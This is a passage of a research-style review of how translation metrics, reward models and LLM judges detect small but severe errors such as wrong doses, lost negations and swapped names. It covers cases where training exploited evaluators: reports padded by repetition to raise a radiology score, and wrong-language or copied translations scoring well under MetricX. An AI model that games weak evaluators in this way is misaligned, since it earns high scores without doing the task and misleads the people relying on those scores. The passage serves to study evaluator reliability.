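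Picking the best output from a pool is harder than choosing between two, even for a judge with no particular blind spot. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of LLM judges on the work of AI research agents, finds that accuracy drops when a judge must pick the one sound item from a group with four to seven flawed ones. Part of such a drop comes from having more chances to make a mistake. If a judge is right on 90% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it would prefer the sound item to all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

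Coarse scores make this worse. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and about two-thirds of comparisons between answers to the same prompt ended in a tie. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When an evaluator uses so few values, a small error affects the choice only if it moves the answer's score from one of those values to another.

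Choosing outputs by a metric also makes the result hard to check. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) ran MBR decoding on 20 candidates per sentence from a strong translation model. For English to Chinese, choosing by COMET raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. The drop in chrF proves little by itself because chrF penalises free wording, but the COMET scores of translations chosen by COMET also became inflated relative to human scores. Choosing by BLEURT, a related metric, also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly. Choosing by Prometheus 2, an LLM judge, raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered the COMET score.

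In the earlier paper *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overrate translations chosen by other neural metrics. Human evaluators judged translations to be better when several metrics were used together to choose them.

None of this work counts wrong digits or lost negations in the chosen translations, so it doesn't show whether choosing with xCOMET, MetricX or a 2026 LLM judge would still leave more of these errors than choosing with BLEU. xCOMET and MetricX might, because a flawed candidate in MBR decoding also serves as a reference for the others, and Kim and colleagues found that both metrics deduct little when the negation in a reference is wrong.

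### Translation metrics as training rewards

Training a model towards outputs that an evaluator scores highly is a form of reinforcement learning. The closest recent test of a blind spot under this kind of training is *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers names that have an established form in the target language, such as titles of books, films and songs. With COMET as the reward, a small language model's xCOMET score for general translation rose from 74.5 to 78.3, but the share of names it translated correctly fell from 20.2% to 18.9%. With a reward that mainly checked whether the output contained an accepted form of the name, the share of correct names rose to 29.3%, and xCOMET also improved, though by less than with the COMET reward.

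Getting a film title right takes knowledge that the source sentence doesn't supply, so a wrong title differs somewhat from a wrong digit. The fall of about one point is also small. But names did not improve even though the general score rose a lot, as one would expect if the reward barely depends on names.

*R3S* (2026) describes a similar case in mathematics. COMET scored a Korean translation that said "quadrilateral" above the correct one, which said "parallelogram", although the error changes the problem to be solved. Across 200 pairs of translated maths problems, COMET agreed with GPT-5 about which translation was better 46% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 59% for general text. GPT-5 is itself an LLM judge, so these rates don't measure COMET's accuracy.

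Some developers now add a separate reward for details. The system in *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines xCOMET with an LLM judge's score and a check that key terms match the reference, on the grounds that xCOMET may not capture terminology adequately.

MetricX has more serious faults when it works without a reference. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that it can give high scores to translations with added text, translations in the wrong language and plain copies of the source, and that reinforcement learning amplifies these faults. In one example, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0 (best), although the target language was Chinese. Their remedy adds a language check and a score for how well the words of the two texts line up. Any reader of the language would notice these errors, so the results show that training can exploit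 MetricX but give little evidence of how well it detects a lost "not".

LLM judges are now also used as rewards. Cohere, an AI company, trained its 2026 translation system on a judge's scores. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that this step improved accuracy of meaning but made translations worse in a few languages with little training data, where the judge was weak. A short further round of training fixed this. An LLM judge also measured the improvement, so an error that both judges overlook would not show up in the results.

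### A radiology metric that rewarded repetition

GREEN is a language model that compares a generated radiology report with a radiologist's report and scores it based on the clinical errors it counts. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GREEN to train models that write chest X-ray reports. For each X-ray, the model wrote four reports, GREEN scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reports became a preference pair. Training then made the higher-scoring report more probable and the other less probable.

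The better and worse reports differed in average length by only 6.9%, but with the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the first model's reports grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. With another training method, they grew by only 13%. A second, stronger model's reports grew by 30%, from 46.8 words to 60.9. This may not have been exploitation, since it brought them close to the radiologists' average of 58.4.

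When a generated report was longer than the reference, Hein and colleagues then divided its GREEN score by the ratio of the two lengths. They chose the training settings by this adjusted score. The first model's reports shortened to an average of 68.7 words. They also scored higher than the untrained model's reports on a separate measure that checks 14 diagnostic labels, so the training had improved their content too.

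Other radiology scores can be exploited in other ways. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried RadGraph-F1 as a reward, which measures overlap between the findings extracted from the generated and reference reports, and got very short reports that improved on no other metric. In *RadMatch* (2026), Corbière, Machado and colleagues cite the 2.5-fold growth under GREEN as a reason to count only errors, so that padding a report doesn't improve its score.

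The growth in length shows that training can exploit GREEN's score, but it is not evidence that GREEN misses negation errors. A metric could penalise every "no pneumothorax" that became "pneumothorax" and still reward repeating a correct finding. Testing whether GREEN misses negation errors would require counting reversed findings in the reports before and after training.

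## Preference-pair tests of reward models

Developers usually train translation metrics on ratings of single translations, but they train reward models on choices between two answers. Preference data of this kind penalises a small but severe error only where the error changed someone's choice.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

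P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 0.1, the higher-scoring response has only about a 52.5% chance, rising to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3.

Because only the gaps between scores matter, a developer could add any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt without changing the probabilities. This training therefore doesn't determine what a score of 4.5 means on its own, which makes reward models awkward for checking one text at a time.

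For each pair in the training data, the developer computes the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used this loss for more than a hundred reward models of their own. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.64 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. The pressure to widen the gap further is 1 − sigmoid(gap), which falls from 0.5 at equal scores to about 0.05 at a gap of 3.

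This makes rare errors hard to learn from preference pairs. Suppose two answers describe how to take a medicine. The first is clearer and more complete and has the right dose, while the second has a dose ten times too high. If the model already scores the first answer 3 points higher for its clarity and completeness, training on the pair pushes the scores apart about a tenth as strongly as training on a pair with equal scores that differs only in the dose. Even that small push applies to every difference between the answers, without singling out the dose. With enough pairs, the model can learn which differences matter, but wrong doses are rare, while length and layout vary in almost every pair. If the clearer answer has the wrong dose and the person choosing overlooks it, the pair trains the model to treat the error as harmless.

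A minimal pair avoids all this, for training as well as for testing.

### RM-Bench

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), an early study, tested reward models on closely similar instructions and found that they did much worse than people. But RewardBench, which became the standard test in 2024, typically paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, and a reward model can often tell those apart by style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect answers for most of *RM-Bench*.

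Their opening example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48. It scored a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47, and a version with the same mistake and a few more words about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.01-point gap between the first two is a 50.25% preference for the correct answer. The extra words raised the score by 0.19 points, nineteen times as much as the mistake lowered it.

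Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, would count the comparison of 4.48 with 4.47 as a full success. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) object to accuracy because a reward model can rank a pair correctly with dangerously low confidence. They suggest tracking the probability the model gives to the correct ranking, and how far it falls when the text changes.

For chat, one of RM-Bench's four domains, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted a mistake into each answer, following a prompt with 23 worked examples. One example adds a third cruciate ligament to the knee, another changes Albert Einstein to Isaac Newton, and another changes Peru to Mexico in a list of countries in the Amazon rainforest. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the mistake, and 183 pairs from 519 questions passed.

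For maths and code, Liu and colleagues used errors from GPT-4o's own attempts instead of planting them. The model attempted each problem several times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, using known answers and automatic tests to tell them apart. In one code problem, the program must round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect attempt uses Python's built-in rounding function, which returns 14, and its longer versions include a false claim that the function meets the requirement. The safety part mostly pairs a refusal with an answer that complies, so the two answers differ throughout.

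Every answer comes in three styles: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and bold type. This lets Liu and colleagues compare a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style, in a plainer style or in a richer one. For the chat questions, some of the accuracies were (in percent, with chance at 50):

| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect answer has the richer style |
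|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 78.5 | 43.9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |

The Skywork model, which had the best average over all four domains, missed about one factual mistake in five when the styles matched. When the incorrect answer was longer or better formatted, it scored that answer higher two times in three. SOLAR, a chatbot whose probabilities for the two answers can serve as scores, did slightly better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so a preference for rich formatting is not inevitable. But its accuracy was close to chance in maths and code.

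Length may still affect the middle column. Correct and incorrect short chat answers have the same average length, but in the detailed styles the incorrect ones are about 16% longer. A model that rewards length would get some of those comparisons wrong for reasons unrelated to facts.

Across all combinations of style, the Skywork model's accuracy was 95.7% for safety, 69.5% for chat, 60.6% for maths and 54.5% for code. Nemotron, which is about forty times larger, did no better in maths and only five points better in code. Nemotron also scores correctness and wordiness separately, which should help with the problem of style. Its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only in safety. In maths and code, the scores for good and bad answers overlapped heavily.

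The results above are for models from 2024. In 2025, Malik and colleagues ran RM-Bench on 17 of their own reward models, and the best scored 71.2%, about one point above the 2024 leader. Higher scores were probably possible at the time, because other developers' models did much better than these 17 on Malik and colleagues' own test.

### RewardBench 2 and its factual errors

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. In most of its six domains, a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The factuality domain, with 475 prompts, is the most relevant here. In one item, a user asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One bad answer gives each team at least four innings in a Test match instead of the correct two, and another invents a "bat-smacking bonus".

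Some of the bad answers were ordinary language model answers that happened to contain a mistake. For the others, Malik and colleagues instructed the model to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

| Evaluator | Type | Factuality | Average of six domains |
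|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | LLM judge | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 69.9 | 73.1 |

These scores (in percent) are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the evaluators in the table. The scores are hard to compare with accuracy on pairs. The model that scored 84.6% failed on 15.4% of the items and lost one to three comparisons on each, so it ordered between 85% and 95% of the individual pairs correctly. By the same calculation, the older Skywork model ordered between 70% and 90% correctly, which is consistent with its 80% on RM-Bench chat pairs in matching styles.

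The two Skywork models are the same size and start from the same family of language models, so scale does not explain the gain of nearly 15 points. Malik and colleagues' training runs suggest that it came from the choice of preference pairs. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% at rejecting off-topic answers when trained on one collection of pairs, but 62.5% and 92.3% when trained on another. Preference data that is better for rejecting off-topic answers can evidently be worse for catching factual errors.

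Claude 3.7 Sonnet had agreed with the label on every factuality item that passed the filter, yet it scored only 73.3% when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge. As a judge, it had to pick the best answer or rate each one from 1 to 10, rather than look for the most accurate answer as it had during filtering. Random variation may explain some of the difference, but an evaluator that can find an error when asked about accuracy may well miss it when asked about overall quality.

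The Ties domain uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and those answers should get similar scores. Part of the mark depends on whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones, which most pair tests don't measure. The same comparison would be useful for a wrong dose, to check whether the deduction for the error is larger than the variation in scores among harmless alternatives. But Ties has only 102 prompts, and its incorrect answers are not small edits to long texts.

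### Natural and induced errors

Malik and colleagues tried three versions of the factuality test, one with bad answers that were all natural mistakes, one with bad answers that all came from an instruction to make errors, and one that mixed the two. The version with natural mistakes was the hardest for reward models, though the researchers give no figures for the difference. They take this as a sign that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. They chose the mixture because natural mistakes alone would have produced too few items.

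Natural mistakes may be harder to detect for several reasons. A model instructed to include errors may produce something outlandish, like the cricket bonus, or put several errors into one answer. An accidental mistake is probable under the model that made it, and may also be probable under a reward model built from a similar language model. Labelling could also contribute. Answers written under an instruction to include errors are very likely to contain one, but only two language models judged which answers contained natural mistakes. If some of those labels are wrong, the natural version would look harder than it is.

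The filter also means that an error both labelling models overlook never enters the test as an error. The natural mistakes in RewardBench 2 are therefore ones that language models can find when asked, and the test can't measure how reward models handle mistakes that the labelling models miss.

The result suggests that a high detection rate on planted errors may overstate how well errors that arise naturally are detected. The size of the overstatement depends on how the errors are planted. A language model asked to write a subtly wrong answer can also change the tone and the argument, which could make the error easier to detect. Replacing "15 mg" with "50 mg" by hand changes only the fact, so there is little reason to expect that error to be easier to detect than the same slip in a natural answer. The ablation tested errors written by a language model, not edits made by hand.

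Reward models might still rank in the same order on induced errors as on natural ones, which would be enough for a developer who only wants to choose between models. Malik and colleagues give no figures for this. A hospital that wants to know how many errors a reward model will miss needs the absolute miss rate, which tests on induced errors may understate.

RM-Bench fits the same pattern, since the Skywork model scored 80.0% on planted chat errors in matching styles and 65.9% on natural maths errors. But maths is also harder to check than general knowledge, so the gap could come from the subject, from whether the errors were planted or natural, or from both.

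### Sensitivity to harmless changes

chrF did well on reversed negations because it penalises almost any edit, and a reward model could pass a test with planted errors in the same way. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested the other half of the problem. They took the pairs in the original RewardBench and changed the prompts or answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately strange, such as ten quotation marks on either side of the text.

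Wu and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways. Accuracy fell for both small and large models, in some cases to below chance, and the model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the changes. In the original mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one has it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%, because much of its apparent skill at finding wrong answers had come from the layout.

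Ordinary rewording lowered accuracy less than the stranger changes did. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5 points on chat and 12 on safety, while the changes as a whole lowered it by 15 points on chat. Scores often shifted a lot even when the ranking stayed the same, and these shifts could hide a small deduction for a wrong digit.

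Later work is more reassuring about paraphrases. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models favour answers that meet a particular user's requirements, and the models' preferences persisted when the researchers reworded the answers. The better answers in that test meet more of the user's requirements, so they probably differ from the worse ones by more than a single wrong fact.

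As a remedy, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. This roughly halved the drop in accuracy on chat, from 15.3 points to 7.9, but lowered accuracy on the unchanged pairs by 3 points. It also helped with kinds of change that were not in the training data.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, training the reward model on paraphrases, could make it worse at catching small severe errors. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with no strict guarantee that each one kept the original meaning. A paraphrase that dropped a "not" would train the reward model to ignore the missing word. Wu and colleagues measured robustness to harmless changes and treated sensitivity to changed meaning as a separate question, so their results don't show whether this happened.

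### Numbers, negations and names

Few studies test text reward models separately on wrong quantities, lost negations and swapped names. RM-Bench probably contains all three, but Liu and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for all factual mistakes in chat. Sorting the 183 pairs by type would not help much, because each type would have too few pairs for a precise estimate. If 45 pairs had a wrong number and a model ranked 80% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

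The closest evidence on numbers comes from mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score solutions to maths problems after altering the questions. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than replacing the whole question with another, and deleting the question changed them least. Most of these were process reward models, which score a solution step by step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also found that process reward models gave much lower scores to solutions whose numbers no longer matched the question.

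So reward models of this kind respond to mismatched numbers, at least when the question is available for comparison. This resembles checking a translation against its source. But these experiments altered the question, not the solution, and could change several numbers at once. They don't show what happens when one figure in a long answer is wrong, especially when the prompt contains no figure to compare it with, as in most questions about medicines.

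The closest direct test of negation uses images. *NegT2IBench* (2026) examines scores, including those from reward models, that rate how well a generated image fits its prompt. It measures rank agreement, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the prompt had one thing to include and nothing to leave out, six similarity and reward scores reached between 20.5 and 49.1. When the prompt had a single negated requirement instead, they fell to between −22.2 and 20.7. Stronger evaluators did not collapse in this way. The result is a reason to run the same test on text, but it can't replace that test, because image scores have to match words to a picture and many were weak even without negation.

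No comparable result exists for names. Some developers already train image–text reward models on captions with every colour, number and spatial word swapped (*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, 2026), and similar edits to chatbot answers would be easy to make. A useful test would need several hundred pairs for each kind of error, plus harmless rewordings for comparison, as with translation metrics.

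## Planted-error tests of language models as judges

An LLM judge can explain its score, so researchers who plant an error in a text can also check whether the explanation mentions it. This is useful because judges miss errors for different reasons. A judge may lack the information needed to recognise the error, have that information but not compare the text with it, or mention the error but barely lower the score. Giving the judge the source could supply the missing information, but it would not help a judge that mentions errors without penalising them.

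### FBI, an early test

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, built FBI, a set of 2,400 altered chatbot answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and then put 22 kinds of errors into copies of them, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or "will have" to "won't have". Graduate students checked the alterations, 516 of which were harmless changes that should not affect the score. Five language models served as judges and missed more than half of the errors on average.

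A miss meant something different in each of the three methods. When the judge scored answers one at a time, it missed an error if the flawed answer did not score lower than the original. When it compared the two answers, it saw them in both orders and had to pick the original both times. In the reference-based test, the judge had the original answer as a reference while it scored the flawed one, and only a perfect 10 counted as a miss. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the first two methods, missed these shares of the errors with its best prompt for factual answers:

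| Planted error | Scored alone | Compared with the original | Scored with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong name | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Fact turned into its opposite | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Fact removed | 64% | 87% | 52% |

The strict counting in the middle column makes the results look worse than they are. On wrong numbers, GPT-4 Turbo picked the original both times in 43 of 72 pairs, called 8 pairs ties, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 21. It never picked the flawed answer both times. If ties and inconsistent verdicts count as half correct, its paired accuracy was about 80%.

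The last column overstates how well the judges caught errors, because taking off a single point counted as a catch. GPT-4 Turbo also took points off 37% of the harmless changes. Llama 3 70B took a point off almost everything, which made it seem even better at catching errors. Of the 69 answers with a wrong number for which it returned a score, only 2 got a perfect score, but 53 got a 9, and only 13% of the harmless changes got a perfect score. The reference was also identical to the flawed answer except for the error, which made the errors easier to find.

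Harmless changes also make prompts harder to compare. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, given a plain prompt, lowered its score for 52% of all errors but also changed its score for 29% of the harmless alterations. With a detailed scoring rubric, the figures were 33% and 4%. So the rubric made the judge less sensitive overall, but arguably no worse at telling errors from harmless changes. The rubric prompt also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction.

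The results for mathematics suggest that many of the misses occurred because the judge lacked the information needed to catch the error. GPT-4 Turbo missed only 14% of errors where a solution miscopied a number from the question, which it could check against the question itself. It missed 59% of wrong numbers in factual answers, where it had to know the correct number. Maths errors may also be easier to find because a wrong number can make the rest of the calculation fail.

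### Errors that a judge must find from its own knowledge

Newer models still miss many altered facts when they have no source to check against. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 79 concerned numbers, dates or units, and 57 concerned names of people, places or organisations. They planted similar errors in other articles, changing every occurrence of the word so that the article would not contradict itself. GPT-5.4 then had to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. It found 39% of them, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong, which gives an F1 of 52%.

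Errors that were inconsistent with the surrounding text were the easiest to find. Those that required outside knowledge to detect were harder, but even then GPT-5.4 did relatively well on wrong units and orders of magnitude. Such errors often produce absurd values, such as a world-record body weight of 635 grams. A dose of 50 mg in place of 15 mg may look ordinary, so the good results for units and orders of magnitude probably don't extend to errors like this.

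On 147 real errors from the corrections, GPT-5.4's F1 was 17%. Malik and colleagues also found natural errors harder to detect than planted ones, but the comparison here is somewhat unfair to the judge because the real errors had already got past the newspaper's staff and were probably harder to spot than average. Some would also be impossible to find without a source, since nobody can tell from general knowledge, for example, that a small company's capital is 35 million yen and not 30 million.

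*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports higher figures for Gemini 3 Flash, which had to improve answers containing planted errors. Without help, it fixed 75% of swapped names and 83% of operator reversals, the paper's closest category to a lost negation. With a short hint written as if by a user, it fixed 84% and 94%. However, this tests revision rather than judging, and a model that rewrites an answer from its own knowledge can remove an error without detecting it.

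Performance may also depend on the language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used a small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, to choose between good answers and damaged copies. The damage included changed numbers, deleted names, and missing, shuffled or repeated sentences. The judge chose correctly 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for only 48% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places.

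These figures pool all five kinds of damage, so a judge that noticed missing sentences but ignored wrong numbers could still have done fairly well. KC also used only one judge, a small model, and ten original answers per language. The edit that deletes names relies partly on capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have, so the test may not be equally hard in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on tasks in 25 languages and found that they also struggled to judge consistently across languages.

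### Showing the judge the source

Running the same judge with and without the source is the most direct way to find out how many failures come from missing information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) did this on several public datasets in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Most of the errors they tested were natural ones that people had already labelled, so the study complements the planted-error tests. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replies that the passages it retrieved don't give the cost. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but flagged the answer when it could see them, because one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

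The clearest results come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the document it still scored far below every judge that had it.

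Stronger models can still be better judges in other settings. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* that panels of frontier models agreed better with developers about which texts were poor than panels of cheaper models did.

A judge can flag most errors without seeing the source, but it may also flag many correct sentences. In a set of news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones without the article. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Gemini missed more errors with the article but raised far fewer false alarms, so a test that counted only missed errors would have rated it worse with the article.

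Giving the judge the source text did not always help. In two sets of translations out of English, it lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the source led the judge to focus on whether the translation kept the meaning, in a language it handled less well. They saw the drop with only one family of judges. The test would be worth repeating with small but severe errors, because finding those requires checking the meaning against the source.

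Results also depend on how the judge is given the source. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, Gemini found 98% as many errors as with the full source but raised more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer and lowered recall by only half a point. Giving the judge a source from a different question raised false alarms to 20.9 per sound answer, compared with 12.4 with no source.

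The three authors work at a company, Hosho, and drew their predictions largely from a 1950s theory of control systems. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set, and 50 went in the expected direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check that they wrote them before running the experiments. The result on the 1,100 claims doesn't depend on the theory and uses labels that were already public. A more striking result, from one dataset, is less secure. The share of errors found rose from 65% to 91% when the judge had the source, but when the researchers matched complaints to errors by quoted text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it.

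Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran a similar comparison using logs of AI agents that looked up test results and ordered medicines in simulated hospital records. Ghafouri took correct logs and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too high, the wrong patient, or milligrams in place of milliequivalents, a unit for electrolytes such as potassium. Six openly available models judged the correct and flawed logs separately.

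To measure whether the judges recognised an error, Ghafouri subtracted the share of correct logs that they flagged from the share of flawed copies that they flagged. A judge that flags everything scores zero. With instructions to check each step, the averages were (in percentage points, except for false alarms):

| What the judge saw | Errors that leave the agent's final answer unchanged | Errors that change the final answer | False alarms |
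|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the hospital records | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The first figure in the top row had to be near zero, because the judge saw the same text for the correct log and the flawed copy. The zero next to it is more informative, because there the judge saw a changed answer, such as one with a wrong test result, but couldn't know the right result. Once the judges had the records, they detected most errors and raised few false alarms, even without a correct version for comparison.

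### Having the information without using it

Wrongly reported test results remained the hardest errors for Ghafouri's judges to detect, even when they had the records. Detection of these errors fell by 18 points when the judges also saw the agent's reasoning. The judges still had the correct values, so missing information cannot explain the drop. They may have accepted the agent's account without checking it against the records. If so, the same problem could arise wherever a judge reads an explanation from the system it is checking.

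A longer source can cause a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues found that providing the full document raised accuracy on long-document summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700. A reference can also distract a judge from the source. On news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary alongside the article lowered Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. The judge seems to have flagged true sentences merely because the reference didn't include them. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer, so the good reference-based results in FBI may not carry over to summaries or translations, where many different texts are acceptable.

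Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested more directly whether judges rely on the reference they are given. They took questions with known answers and replaced the reference answer with a wrong name or term. The judge had to say whether a candidate answer agreed with the reference, regardless of whether the reference was true. In a question about a goalkeeper, the reference was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, so a perfect judge would accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

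GPT-4o often failed at this, and its accuracy fell by 8 to 49 points depending on the questions and on how plausible the replacement was. With random replacements in a set of science questions, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own beliefs, so the judges could follow the procedure but tended to disregard references that contradicted those beliefs. Accuracy also fell more for famous replacements and for facts that never change.

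Instructing GPT-4o more strongly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, although this helped when the replacements were plausible.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 3 points on any set of questions, which casts doubt on their description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. A reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also did much better than the ordinary version, losing 14 points rather than 49 on the science questions with random replacements. Larger models were not consistently better, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

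The judges' accuracy fell most when both the reference and the candidate contained the replacement. In those cases they rejected candidates that matched the reference, so their mistakes were false alarms rather than missed errors. The same habit could hide an error if a translation replaced something surprising in the source with something familiar. For example, if a doctor deliberately prescribed an unusual dose and a translation gave the usual one, a judge that trusted its own knowledge over the source could prefer the wrong translation. Lee and colleagues tested short answers to questions, so their results don't show how often this would happen in translation.

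### Noticing an error without penalising it

Doddapaneni and colleagues had another model read GPT-4 Turbo's explanations when its score had not fallen, to count the errors it mentioned but did not penalise. The explanation mentioned a mistake in only 140 of about 900 such cases. The count was 3 of 44 for wrong numbers and 6 of 42 for facts turned into their opposites, so GPT-4 Turbo mostly gave no sign of noticing the factual errors it missed. In mathematics, where researchers had changed only the final answer, the explanation mentioned a mistake in 16 of 43 missed cases, so failure to adjust the score was a much larger part of the problem there.

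This count leaves out cases where a judge detects a severe error but lowers the score too little, because FBI treated any deduction as a success. In the reference-based test, GPT-4 Turbo gave 21 of 74 answers with a wrong number a score of 9 out of 10. That may be fair for an error in a minor date in a long essay, but a wrong dose should lower the score by far more than one point. The results don't show how the size of the deduction varied with the harm an error could do.

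Recent models can also avoid an error without pointing it out. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight models act as judges in court, with a planted error in a lawyer's submission and the correct record available. The models repeated the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but with the ordinary prompt they named and rejected it in 9%. This rose to 25% when the prompt stated their obligation to do so. Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others, at 53% with the ordinary prompt and 84% with the stated obligation.

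An evaluator that doesn't mention the lawyer's mistake has failed to report an error, although a legal ruling can be sound without mentioning it. The models rarely repeated the errors, but this doesn't show that they had checked the record, because they may have remembered the real cases from training. The prompt had a large effect on reporting, so a test that uses a general instruction may underestimate how many errors an evaluator would report if told to look for them.

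### Revising text on a judge's advice

Some systems send a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the text and have it revise. False alarms matter more in these systems because they can lead the model to change something that was right. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program, rather than an LLM judge, counted how many requirements the responses met before and after one revision.

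| Feedback to the model | Requirements met | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | | |
| Complaints from a judge without the instructions | 70% | 90 | 331 |
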